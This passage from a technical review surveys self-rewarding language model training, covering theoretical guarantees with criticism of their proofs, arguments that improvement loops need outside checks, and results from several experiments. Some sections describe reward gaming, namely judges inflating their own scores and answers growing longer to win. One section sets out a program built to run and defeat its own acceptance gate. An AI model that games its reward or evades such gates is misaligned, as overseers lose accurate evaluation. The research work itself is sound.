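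Sharpening improves accuracy only if the answers a model gives the highest probability are also good. Huang and colleagues call this a tacit assumption of their framework and tested it on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. On the MATH problems, Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, tended to give noticeably higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its incorrect ones. The assumption looks weaker on trivia, because Gemma-2-2B lost a lot of accuracy when Rodriguez and colleagues trained its verdicts to follow its answer probabilities.

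### A guarantee for repeated self-training

Huang and colleagues analyse sharpening towards the answers that a single starting model prefers. Fu, Wang and colleagues (*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, 2026) extend the analysis to a model that is its own reward model in every round, and claim the first rigorous guarantees for this kind of training.

The reward for an answer is the log-probability that the current model gives it, log π(y|x), so no judge reads the answer. In each round, the model writes two answers to each of n prompts, and training adjusts the model until the difference between the answers' implicit rewards matches the difference between their log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues defend this reward with experiments in which it beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Because probabilities must add up to one, the model can't raise all its rewards at once. A prompted judge has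 no such limit, and other researchers have proved that it can benefit from inflating its own grade.

If training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model asked for Bruce Willis's first name answers John 60% of the time and Walter, the correct answer, 40% of the time. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so one round raises John's probability to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. The next two rounds raise it to 84% and 96%. The model becomes nearly certain of the wrong name. If it had started with Walter at 60%, Walter would have risen to 96% in the same way.

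Fu and colleagues track this process with what they call the policy condition number:

κ = average over prompts of 1/π(y*|x), where y* is the model's likeliest answer

This is the same formula as Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. If the favourite answer has a probability of 50% on one prompt and 10% on another, κ is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt has a κ of 1. In the Bruce Willis example, κ falls from 1.67 to 1.44, then 1.20, then 1.04.

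Long answers make κ very large. If no token in a 20-token answer has a probability above 80%, the whole answer has a probability of at most about 1%, and κ is at least about 87. If no token in a 100-token answer has a probability above 90%, κ is at least about 38,000.

The first theorem concerns a single round. Fu and colleagues say that training fails on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite answer a probability of 50% or less. They prove that there are cases in which the failure rate is at least about √(κ₀ log|Π|/n), where κ₀ is the condition number before training and |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from. In these cases, if κ₀ log|Π| is about as large as n, some constant share of prompts fails whatever the method. The theorem doesn't show that a typical model with a poor start would fail in the same way.

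The main theorem concerns T rounds. It bounds the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is:

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the model's most likely answer and its second most likely, across all prompts and rounds, and c is the lowest probability that the model ever gives its most likely answer. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues think this explains why repeated self-training works, because the early rounds make up for a poor starting model and after that the error depends only on the amount of data.

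For example, with 10,000 pairs per round, κ₀ = 100, c = 0.01, and γ = δ = 0.5, the bound on the failure rate is 0.80 after one round, 0.52 after two, and 0.44 after three. It never falls below 0.40.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The improvement in that example can't exceed a factor of two, whatever numbers are chosen. By definition, c covers every round, including the model before any training. The starting model therefore gives its most likely answer a probability of at least c on every prompt, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. This means the second term in the brackets is never larger than the first, and removing it at most halves the bound. A poor start still weakens the bound after many rounds, because it also lowers c, which stays in the first term.

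Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the effect of the starting point negligible. It is proportional to log(cκ₀). Since cκ₀ is at most 1, this logarithm is zero or negative, so the formula never gives a positive number of rounds.

The proof has a related problem in its central step, a contraction that bounds κ by moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards a value U in each round, so that the effect of the starting value fades. In the proof as written, U is larger than 1 + 1/c, but κ can never exceed 1/c, by the definition of c. So κ always starts below U, and the contraction gives a looser limit on κ than the assumption alone. An earlier line of the proof contains a tighter bound that might support a real contraction, but Fu and colleagues loosen it before they use it.

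Other assumptions are standard in learning theory but hard for language models to meet. The set of models that training can reach has to include the ideal result of each update. The bound also grows as γ shrinks, and long answers often have near-identical alternatives with similar probabilities. If the most likely answer has a probability of 2.0% and a version with one different word has 1.9%, γ is at most 0.05 and the bound is at least 20 times as large as it would be with a γ of 1. The proof also requires a β of about 1/√n or less. With 10,000 pairs, a β of 0.01 raises the probabilities to the power of 101, whereas the Bruce Willis example squared them. One perfect update would then put the odds for John at about 6 × 10¹⁷ to 1. In this setting, further rounds can only correct errors from learning on a limited sample.

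Fu and colleagues work out the theory in detail for linear softmax models, in which the score of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features. They say extending it to transformers, the architecture of today's language models, is a major open problem.

### Consistent about what

Fu and colleagues write that κ reflects a model's "internal consistency", by which they mean that the model usually gives the answer it scores highest, not that its answers agree with its verdicts. The score is the answer's probability, so even before any training the model ranks answers by how likely it is to give them, and training only strengthens these tendencies.

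Whether this improves accuracy depends on how often the model's favourite answer is right. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and on each one the model gives its favourite 60% of the time. If the favourite is right on 70% of questions, the model is right 54% of the time before training, and many rounds of squaring bring this close to 70%. If the favourite is right on only 30% of questions, the theorem still holds, but accuracy falls from 46% towards 30%.

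Even a model that is usually right can get worse, because the reward goes to a particular wording. Suppose a model expresses the right answer in three ways, each with a probability of 20%, so it is right 60% of the time. It gives one wrong answer 25% of the time, and the remaining 15% is spread evenly over fifteen other wrong answers. One round of squaring raises its accuracy to 65%, because it removes the scattered mistakes. The next three rounds lower it to 55%, 33% and 8%, because the most likely text was wrong from the start. Rodriguez and colleagues' correction for common wording is one way to reduce this problem.

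A prompted judge can give a high score to an answer that the model rarely writes, so training can change which answer the model favours. This is an advantage over the squaring example, where the favourite never changes. Fu and colleagues' theorems therefore don't apply directly to training with a prompted judge, although the researchers say their bound matches experiments of that kind, in which gains came early and then levelled off. Song and colleagues' shrinking gap would also produce this pattern, so the pattern can't show which explanation is right.

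### Arguments that a loop needs outside checks

Two papers from 2026 argue that a model can't keep improving without a check from outside the loop. Zenil and colleagues start with a model that learns to imitate its own output. The expected loss is the entropy of the old model's output, which training can't change, plus a measure of how far the new model is from the old one. The loss is lowest when the two are identical, so perfect self-imitation leaves the model unchanged.

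With a limited number of samples, the model does change, but at random. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If each round draws N answers and takes their frequencies as the new probabilities, diversity falls by a fraction 1/N per round on average. For a 60–40 split, diversity starts at 0.48 and, with ten answers per round, averages 0.17 after ten rounds. Eventually only one answer remains. This is the answer that started at 60% in 60% of cases, whereas squaring the probabilities leads to that answer every time.

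These results don't cover self-grading, because filtering by a score changes what the model imitates. Zenil and colleagues argue, without a theorem, that if the same model supplies the answers, the training targets and the grades, its score may rise because it agrees with itself more, and this can't be distinguished from real improvement using only information in the loop. John's rise from 60% to 96% is an example. Zenil and colleagues don't insist on human involvement. A chess program can generate all its own games and still improve, because the rules determine who won. A proof checker or a program's measured running time can serve the same purpose.

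*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that proposes changes to itself and an automated gate, such as a reward model or a test suite, that must accept or reject each one. The paper proves that no such gate can accept every possible improvement and reject every change that isn't an improvement.

The proof constructs a change that defeats the gate. It starts with a program that scores 0 and proposes replacing it with one that first runs the gate on itself. The new program behaves badly and scores 0 if the gate accepts it, and behaves well and scores 1 if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help if the gate has to be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. Hiding the gate makes the bad change harder to find, but the change still exists.

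This is a worst-case result about programs that can run for any length of time and simulate their own gate, and a language model's answer to a mathematics question does neither. Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate has a time limit and a finite list of candidates to check, but the guarantees then apply only to the score within the time limit.

That limited score can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. In another of their constructions, reduced here to ten tasks, a program solves all ten correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so the gate gives it 0. Each update makes the program fast on one task and wrong on another. The gate accepts every update because the score rises. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating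 the evaluation from time to time with a larger time limit, which would expose the loss.

None of this favours a fixed reward model over a unified model, because a fixed reward model is also an automated gate. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person isn't a computable procedure, but this doesn't show that people judge well.

Zenil and colleagues work out how much outside checking a loop needs in a simple case. In each round, the new model is a mixture of the old model and a fixed outside source. The outside source's share can shrink towards zero and still remove all of the model's initial error in the long run, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the error is left after 99 rounds, although the outside source supplies just 1% of the last mixture. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial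 error is never removed. The calculation treats the outside source as correct. If the source were human preference labels, the model would also move towards the labellers' mistakes.

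## Experiments that train a model on its own preferences

Theory does not settle how much outside checking a language model needs when it learns from its own judgments. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on a few thousand human-written examples and then had it label its own training data.

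### The self-rewarding loop

Each round starts with a separate language model writing a new prompt in the style of the human examples. The model in training writes four answers, then scores each one using a judge prompt that awards up to five points, one each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Its scores vary between attempts, so it scores every answer three times and the researchers take the average.

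The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If the four averages are 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3, the first answer is preferred, the last is rejected, and the researchers do not use the middle two. If all four averages are equal, they discard the prompt. They then train the model on the pairs, and the trained model writes and judges the answers in the next round. The first round of self-labelling gave 3,964 pairs and the second gave 6,942.

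Fu and colleagues' guarantee for repeated self-training applies to a simplified version of this loop that uses an answer's log-probability instead of the judge's score.

### Direct preference optimisation and the implicit reward

Yuan and colleagues train on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) devised for human preference data in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Like reinforcement learning with a reward model, DPO aims to maximise the average net reward, r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is the reference model that the policy started from.

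Suppose one answer to a prompt has a higher net reward than another. Moving a little probability from the worse answer to the better one would raise the average, so this policy can't be the best one. Under the best policy, every answer to a prompt must therefore have the same net reward, which can be written c(x):

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = c(x)

Moving the penalty to the other side gives the reward in terms of the policy:

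r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x)

This formula, called the implicit reward, recovers the reward for which a given policy is the best one, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the reference model answers Walter 40% of the time and John 60%, a reward model gives Walter 1 and John 0, and β is 1. The best policy multiplies each probability by e^(r/β) and rescales them, so Walter rises to 64.4% and John falls to 35.6%. Applying the formula to these probabilities gives log(0.644/0.4) = 0.48 for Walter and log(0.356/0.6) = −0.52 for John. These differ by 1, as the original rewards did.

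The constant c(x) depends on every possible answer to the prompt, so nobody can calculate it for a real language model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and c(x) cancels. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is then

σ(β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))

DPO minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over the labelled pairs. The calculation needs only the policy and a frozen copy of the reference model. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. Pairs that the implicit reward already ranks correctly have less effect on the update.

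Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1, so training has to raise the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, for the predicted preference to reach 73%. Making each token of a 200-token answer only about 5% more likely is enough.

The formula does not depend on who labelled the pairs, so the self-rewarding loop can replace human labels with the model's own verdicts. A model trained this way has two scores for any answer, its verdict when prompted as a judge and its implicit reward, and DPO does not force them to agree.

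### What the loop gained, and from what

On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate rose from 9.94% after training on the human examples to 15.38% after one round of self-labelling and 20.44% after two. Yuan and colleagues also measured how often the model ordered pairs of answers the same way as human rankings held back from training. This agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although the self-labelled data contained no examples of judging.

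Most of the model's improvement as a judge came from human rankings. Its judging accuracy was 65.1% before it trained on any judging examples. Training on human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and the two rounds of self-labelling added another three points.

The human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. Yuan and colleagues took 3,200 top-ranked answers for the model to imitate. An early version of the model wrote the judging examples by scoring other ranked answers and explaining its scores. The researchers kept its output only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 examples.

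Several other outside signals remained. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, wrote the new prompts, and Meta had trained it with over a million human annotations. The researchers chose when to stop each round of training by having Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare answers to 253 validation prompts. They also chose the judge prompt. With an alternative prompt that described five levels of quality, the early model's accuracy was 26.6%, less than half of what it reached with the prompt they used.

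The gains are hard to interpret because the average answer on AlpacaEval became 2.3 times as long over the same rounds, and the win rate, which GPT-4 judged, was not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues say that length may explain part of the result. Three people who compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the later models, but all three had co-written the paper.

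The loop did little for mathematics and logical reasoning. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loop mainly teaches the model to make better use of knowledge it already has, similar to Huang and colleagues' account of sharpening. Yuan's group called its results preliminary because it had run one model for three rounds, including the first on human data, and expected the gains to level off.

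### Judging the judgments

The loop trains the model to write better answers but not directly to judge them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University added a step in which the model compares its own judgments. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one 11 times. The researchers pick the answer whose scores vary the most, since the model is least certain about it. The model then compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and chooses the one that follows the scoring criteria better. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair, and the researchers use DPO to train the model on these pairs along with the usual pairs of answers.

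The researchers also controlled for length. Among answers with scores close to the top, they chose the shortest as the preferred one, and among those close to the bottom, the longest as the rejected one. Average length rose only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters over four rounds.

With the extra step, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 22.9% for the original model to 39.4%. Plain self-rewarding with the same control on length reached 35.5%. Both methods first trained the model on the Open Assistant judging examples, which raised the score to 25.5%, so the self-labelled rounds added about 14 points with the extra step and 10 without it. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 29.1% with the extra step and 27.3% without it, a difference within the margin of error.

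This is fairly good evidence that a model can do without a fixed reward model on chat prompts. A rival method started from the same model, used an outside reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data, and scored 38.8%. When the researchers replaced the model's own verdicts with those of Starling-RM-34B, a reward model four times its size, the first round reached only 24.6%, against 27.9% with self-judging. They suspect Starling prefers long answers.

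The evidence that the model became a better judge is weaker. The researchers measured how often the model agreed with GPT-4 on 170 pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had a clear preference. The original model agreed 56.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after four rounds with the extra step and 53.0% after four rounds without it. Guessing would give 50%, and the sampling error is about four points. In a different test, the model chose the best and worst of its own answers and GPT-4 checked the choice. The two methods finished almost equal, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

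The extra step also inflated the scores. The model chose the judgment with the higher score in 63% of comparisons after one round and in 97.7% after two. DPO then trained it to give higher scores, and the average score it gave rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5. As with GRPO, raising every score equally would do no harm, but the scale stops at 5, so answers become harder to tell apart as their scores approach the limit. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and used only pairs of answers in the last two.

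The outside signals were human-ranked judging examples, the instruction training that Meta had already given the starting model, and 20,000 prompts that Llama-2-70B-Chat wrote.

### Agreement with the previous round

*CREAM* ranks answers by their implicit reward, measured against the model before any training, instead of using a judge prompt. It does this because judge prompts worked poorly in its experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, where scores fell after the first round of self-labelling.

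In the first round of self-labelling, the model has trained only on about 3,400 human-annotated examples. Its implicit reward measures how much those examples raised the probability of each answer. The labels therefore come indirectly from the human data, though no person ranked the answers. DPO then pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved, even where that direction is mistaken.

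*CREAM* ranks the same five answers to a prompt with both the current model and the model from one round earlier. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The consistency rate is (τ + 1)/2 = 0.8, and the method averages it over all prompts. If the average is also 0.8, the training loss is 0.8 times the DPO loss for each pair plus 0.2 times the DPO loss for the reversed pair. Minimising this loss trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked answer with a probability of 80% instead of near certainty. At a rate of 0.5, the model would learn to treat the two answers as equally good.

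The experiments measured average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, common sense and mathematics questions, in per cent, after two rounds of self-labelling:

| | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human examples only | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| Outside reward model | 82.12 | 59.35 |

Llama-3 gained slightly more from its own rankings than from an outside reward model, even though that model had the benchmark's correct answers to improve its labels. Llama-2, the weaker model, lost nine points with plain self-rewarding. Weighting by consistency prevented the loss but added only one point, while the outside reward model added ten. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that models with little ability to judge gain little from their own judgments.

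The researchers also tried several hand-set weights and chose the best one. Llama-2 reached 49.95%, almost the same as with the measured rate. For that model, training with less confidence therefore mattered more than the exact weight. Llama-3 reached only 81.29%, and most of its gain over plain self-rewarding came from using the measured rate.

With plain self-rewarding on Llama-3, the consistency rate between successive rounds was 0.39 and then 0.46, so the model reversed its earlier ranking of a pair more often than it kept it. With *CREAM*, the rate was 0.73 and then 0.92. Stable rankings can still be wrong, and even with *CREAM* at most about 70% of the rankings matched the correct order. At a rate of 0.92, *CREAM*'s weighting also does little to restrain the model.

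### When the judge and the implicit reward disagree

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, another small open model, with Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop. After each round, they checked whether the judge prompt and the implicit reward scored the same answer higher in each pair. On new pairs, the two scores disagreed 49.5% of the time after the first round, 50.3% after the second and 52.5% after the third. On pairs from the previous round, which the model had just learned from, they disagreed 48% to 50% of the time.

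Two coins tossed separately would disagree as often as the two scores did. One of the scores could still be accurate, because if the other is a coin toss, they disagree half the time anyway. Two scores that are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes would also disagree on 48% of pairs. But the judge was probably close to guessing, since the trained Mistral-7B's verdicts on RewardBench were right only about 50% of the time.

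Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement on old pairs. The judge may have improved and now rejects its earlier labels, or it may have stayed poor because nothing in the loop trains it to judge. An accuracy of 50% favours the second explanation.

#### The consistency loss

The Self-Consistent Internal Rewards method uses a model's implicit reward and its verdict as a judge to estimate the probability that answer 1 is better than answer 2. The DPO formula converts the implicit reward into this probability. For the judge, it is the probability of the token for answer 1 in the verdict, averaged over two judge prompts and both orders of the answers. If either estimate favours one of the answers with a probability above 70%, that estimate becomes a fixed target, and training moves the other towards it.

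The loss has two parts. One measures the distance between the two probabilities, and the other penalises uncertainty. Without the penalty, the model could satisfy the loss by rating every pair 50–50. When the two parts are added together, the result simplifies to

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

where p is the target's probability that answer 1 is better and q is the probability in training. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of answer 1 and the implicit reward gives it 40%. Only the judge passes the 70% threshold, so p is 0.8 and q is 0.4, and the loss is 1.05. If q rises to 0.8, which would be perfect agreement, the loss falls to 0.50. If q rises to 1, it falls to 0.22. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward is certain, even though the target is only 80% sure. So the method trains for confidence as well as agreement, and a mistake that one score makes with 80% confidence can become a near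 certainty in the other.

#### Training only on agreed pairs

The model trains with DPO only on pairs where the two scores currently favor the same answer. In the example, the pair is excluded at first because the judge score favors answer 1 and the implicit reward favors answer 2. It is included once the consistency loss has raised the implicit reward above 50%. The labels are checked at every training step, while Yuan and colleagues fix them at the start of each round.

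If each score is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the verdicts on which they agree are right 69% of the time. Zhou and colleagues found that agreed verdicts on RewardBench were indeed more accurate than either score alone. But the consistency loss pulls the scores together, so their mistakes become less independent and agreement becomes weaker evidence that a verdict is right. This problem did not appear within three rounds. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, the accuracy of agreed verdicts rose from round to round under the new method, while it fell under plain self-rewarding.

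#### Results

The scores for Mistral-7B on length-controlled AlpacaEval, in per cent, and the average length of its answers, in characters, were as follows:

| Source of the preference labels | Score before | Score after 3 rounds | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judge prompt (plain self-rewarding) | 10.65 | 10.74 | 965 | 1,192 |
| Own implicit reward | 10.66 | 14.15 | 952 | 1,390 |
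| Outside reward model | 10.18 | 15.91 | 945 | 1,291 |
| Self-Consistent Internal Rewards | 10.81 | 24.92 | 953 | 1,941 |

The new method gained 14 points, far more than training with Skywork-Reward, a strong outside reward model. Plain self-rewarding gained nothing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the outside reward model did worse because it was trained on answers unlike those the policy was writing. Lu and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed reward models, but the experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

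Answers doubled in length under the new method. The benchmark corrects for length, and Zhou and colleagues add a length penalty to both scores in later rounds, but no statistical correction is perfect. The correction made a large difference for Mistral-7B-Instruct under plain self-rewarding, where answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The model's uncorrected win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, but its corrected score rose only from 23.5% to 24.0%. Under the new method, its corrected score rose from 22.1% to 35.0% and its answers grew to 2,161 characters. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed for either model, so the gains are in how the models write answers to everyday requests.

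The paper's title credits self-consistency for the improvement, but the experiments only partly support this. Zhou and colleagues started with the model after two rounds, when it scored 18.49%, and repeated the third round with one component removed each time. The full method reached 24.92%, compared with 22.69% without the consistency loss and 22.43% without the rule about agreed pairs. Removing any of the other components, such as the length penalty or the second judge prompt, lowered the score by 1.1 to 1.5 points.

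The consistency loss therefore accounts for about 2.2 of the 6.4 points gained in the third round. Its share of the gain over all three rounds is unknown, because the model had already trained with it for two rounds before the comparison. With 805 prompts, a score near 24% has a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points, so the ranking of the components is also uncertain.

The new method also differed from plain self-rewarding in more than consistency. It compares two answers at once, while the plain version scores each answer separately, as Yuan and colleagues did. The two methods learned to judge from different examples. For the new method, Zhou and colleagues presented each of 500 human preference pairs from Open Assistant in four ways, which gave 2,000 examples. For the plain version, they had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score answers and kept its scores when they matched the human preference.

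The other outside signals were 1,030 examples from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and 5,000 from Alpaca, whose examples came from an OpenAI model. The prompts for every round also came from Alpaca. After this starting data, the training used no human labels or outside verdicts, whereas Lu and colleagues' unified training uses human rankings throughout.

### Consistency within a chain of reasoning

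In mathematics, a model can also check itself by comparing its working with its final answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses this comparison to build a reward called CoVo, short for consistency and volatility.

The model attempts each problem several times and reaches different answers, such as 12 and 15. The researchers split each attempt into steps. After every step, they calculate how likely the model would be to give 12 or 15 if it had to answer at that point. Consistency is the share of steps at which the attempt's final answer is the more likely one. Volatility is the number of the last step at which another answer is more likely, divided by the total number of steps. If an attempt has ten steps numbered from 0 to 9, ends in 12, and favours 15 only at steps 1 and 3, its consistency is 0.8 and its volatility is 0.3.

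On samples from MATH and from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correct attempts tended to favour their final answer early and stay with it, while incorrect attempts changed direction more and converged later. The reward is based on this pattern and combines the consistency and volatility of all attempts that end in the same answer, so those attempts all receive the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues combine consistency and volatility by treating each attempt as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. They add the arrows for one answer and divide the length of the sum by the number of attempts. The reward doesn't always fall as volatility rises, although they say it does. With a single attempt, the reward equals that attempt's consistency, whatever its volatility. Two attempts with a consistency of 0.8 and volatilities of 0.1 and 0.9 receive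 0.74, but if both volatilities are 0.9, they receive the full 0.8. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between attempts, and by at most 12%, so the reward mostly measures consistency.

They also add a bonus for steps that the model considered unlikely, so that its attempts differ enough to compare. Zhang and colleagues criticise rewards based on majority votes with the example of a model that answers 0 to every problem, which would agree with itself perfectly.

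Training with a reward that used no answer key raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on a set of MATH problems from 47.0% to 51.2%, and reinforcement learning with an answer key raised it to 51.8%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 65.4% with worked examples in its prompt to 68.2% after training without the key, which was better than two methods that used the key, including GRPO. The reward without a key came close to the one with it, but the models had at most 7 billion parameters and gained only a few points with either reward.

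CoVo uses no labels and no separate reward model. The problems came from an existing training set for reasoning models, and the starting models were already instruction-tuned. The reward also requires final answers that a program can compare, which open-ended requests don't have.

### Consistency among a judge's own verdicts

In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea only to the judge. They train a language model at Baidu to read a question and two answers, write a critique and choose the better answer. The model doesn't learn to write answers itself, so a developer could freeze it and use it as an ordinary reward model.

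For each pair, the model gives eight verdicts, scored +1 for answer 2 and −1 for answer 1. The researchers average these scores and add the average of the labels the model gave the pair in earlier rounds. The sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if three of the eight verdicts favour answer 2, the verdicts average −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the total is +0.25, so the new label is answer 2. The three verdicts that match it earn +1 and the other five earn −1, even though they were the majority. The past labels are meant to stop the model from following every temporary change in its verdicts, but they can also preserve an early mistake.

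A smaller reward of 0.1 goes to verdicts that match the label and whose critiques most closely resemble the other critiques. A separate, fixed model measures the resemblance by turning each critique into a list of numbers.

Average accuracy on five tests of judging, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning with labels | 69.8 | 72.5 |
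| Majority vote of current verdicts | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| Current and past verdicts | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Current and past verdicts, plus critiques | 71.0 | 73.5 |

The full method beat training with labels by about one point for both models. Without the reward for critiques, the larger model did slightly worse than training with labels, so its advantage depended on that reward, which uses another model. The starting models could already judge well, unlike Mistral-7B in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which makes their own verdicts more useful as training labels.

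## Experiments that merge the policy and the reward model

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop uses human rankings only in its first round. Lu and colleagues' method, Unified Reward and Policy Optimization (URPO), uses preference rankings throughout. It trains one model to both answer and judge in a single run of reinforcement learning. Each batch mixes mathematics and coding problems, questions with several ranked answers, and open-ended requests.

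Lu and colleagues used three kinds of data: about 119,000 reasoning problems, 180,000 open-ended prompts, and rankings from five public collections. The model writes eight outputs for every prompt, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The three kinds of data differ only in where the score comes from. The researchers removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model so that the model would explore more.

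### Learning to judge from ranked answers

The model practises judging by reading a question with its answers and writing a list of scores. The reward is Kendall's τ between the order given by these scores and the labelled order. *CREAM* uses the same measure to compare rounds.

Suppose the labels rank answer A first, B second and C third. If the model scores them 8, 6 and 4, all three pairs are in the right order and the reward is 1. If it scores them 8, 5 and 6, B and C are in the wrong order and the reward is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A tie counts as neither right nor wrong, so scores of 8, 6 and 6 give a reward of 0.67. Reversing the whole order gives −1.

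GRPO then makes the lists that best match the labels more likely.

### Scoring its own answers

For an open-ended prompt, the URPO model writes eight answers, reads all eight in the same judging format and scores each one. The update uses those scores as rewards to change how likely the answers are, but the text that contains the scores earns no reward, because there is no label to compare it with. Only preference labels therefore train the model's judging directly, and the model is not rewarded for grading itself more generously. Other updates still affect its judging indirectly, because both roles use the same weights.

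Kendall's τ depends only on order, so scores of 9, 2 and 1 earn the same reward as 7, 6 and 5. The model therefore never learns from the labels how far apart to place its scores, but the spacing affects training when the scores become rewards. GRPO turns 9, 2 and 1 into +1.40, −0.56 and −0.84, which makes the middle answer less likely. It turns 7, 6 and 5 into +1.22, 0 and −1.22, which pushes the middle answer's probability neither up nor down.

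Lu and colleagues leave out the open-ended prompts for the first 100 training steps, so that the model is trained to judge on labelled rankings before its own scores are used as rewards.

### Results against a frozen reward model

For comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the same preference data to write the same kind of score list, then froze it. This frozen model scored the open-ended answers of a policy that trained on the same kinds of reasoning problems and open-ended prompts. The table gives AlpacaEval scores, with GPT-4o as the judge, and average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems, both in per cent. The starting models include a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had first trained to imitate example answers, and OctoThinker-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 with extra pretraining on reasoning.

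| Starting model | AlpacaEval before | Frozen reward model | URPO | Maths before | Frozen reward model | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 41.61 | 42.24 | 44.84 | 24.73 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after imitation | 14.53 | 39.38 | 42.36 | 26.57 | 31.64 | 31.83 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 20.75 | 36.77 | 39.25 | 18.81 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 28.70 | 36.15 | 41.49 | 18.87 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

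URPO has the higher AlpacaEval score in all four comparisons, by 2.5 to 5.3 points. With 805 prompts, each score has a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so a single lead of 2.5 points could be chance, but four leads in the same direction are more persuasive. The gains from training are small for the main model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 41.61 before this training, and training with the frozen reward model added less than one point, while URPO added about three. Lu and colleagues don't say whether these scores include the correction for length.

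URPO's lead in mathematics is less consistent, at 3 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1 point for OctoThinker, and close to zero for the other two starting models. Most of the 3-point lead comes from small competition sets. On AIME, an American school competition, Lu and colleagues report 16.46% for URPO against 12.08% for the policy with the frozen reward model, which they describe as a 36% relative improvement. The models attempted 60 problems from two years of AIME eight times each, and URPO was right in 79 of the 480 attempts, compared with 58 for the other policy.

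### Which data produced the gains

Both methods use the same answer keys for mathematics, so a better judge of open-ended answers can't be the direct cause of a lead in mathematics. Lu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on different mixes of data, which helps to explain the lead:

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Maths | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings, reasoning and open-ended prompts | 44.84 | 35.66 | not reported |
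| Rankings and reasoning | 31.43 | 35.03 | 85.15 |
| Rankings and open-ended prompts | 43.11 | 28.58 | 84.70 |
| Reasoning and open-ended prompts | not reported | not reported | 62.39 |

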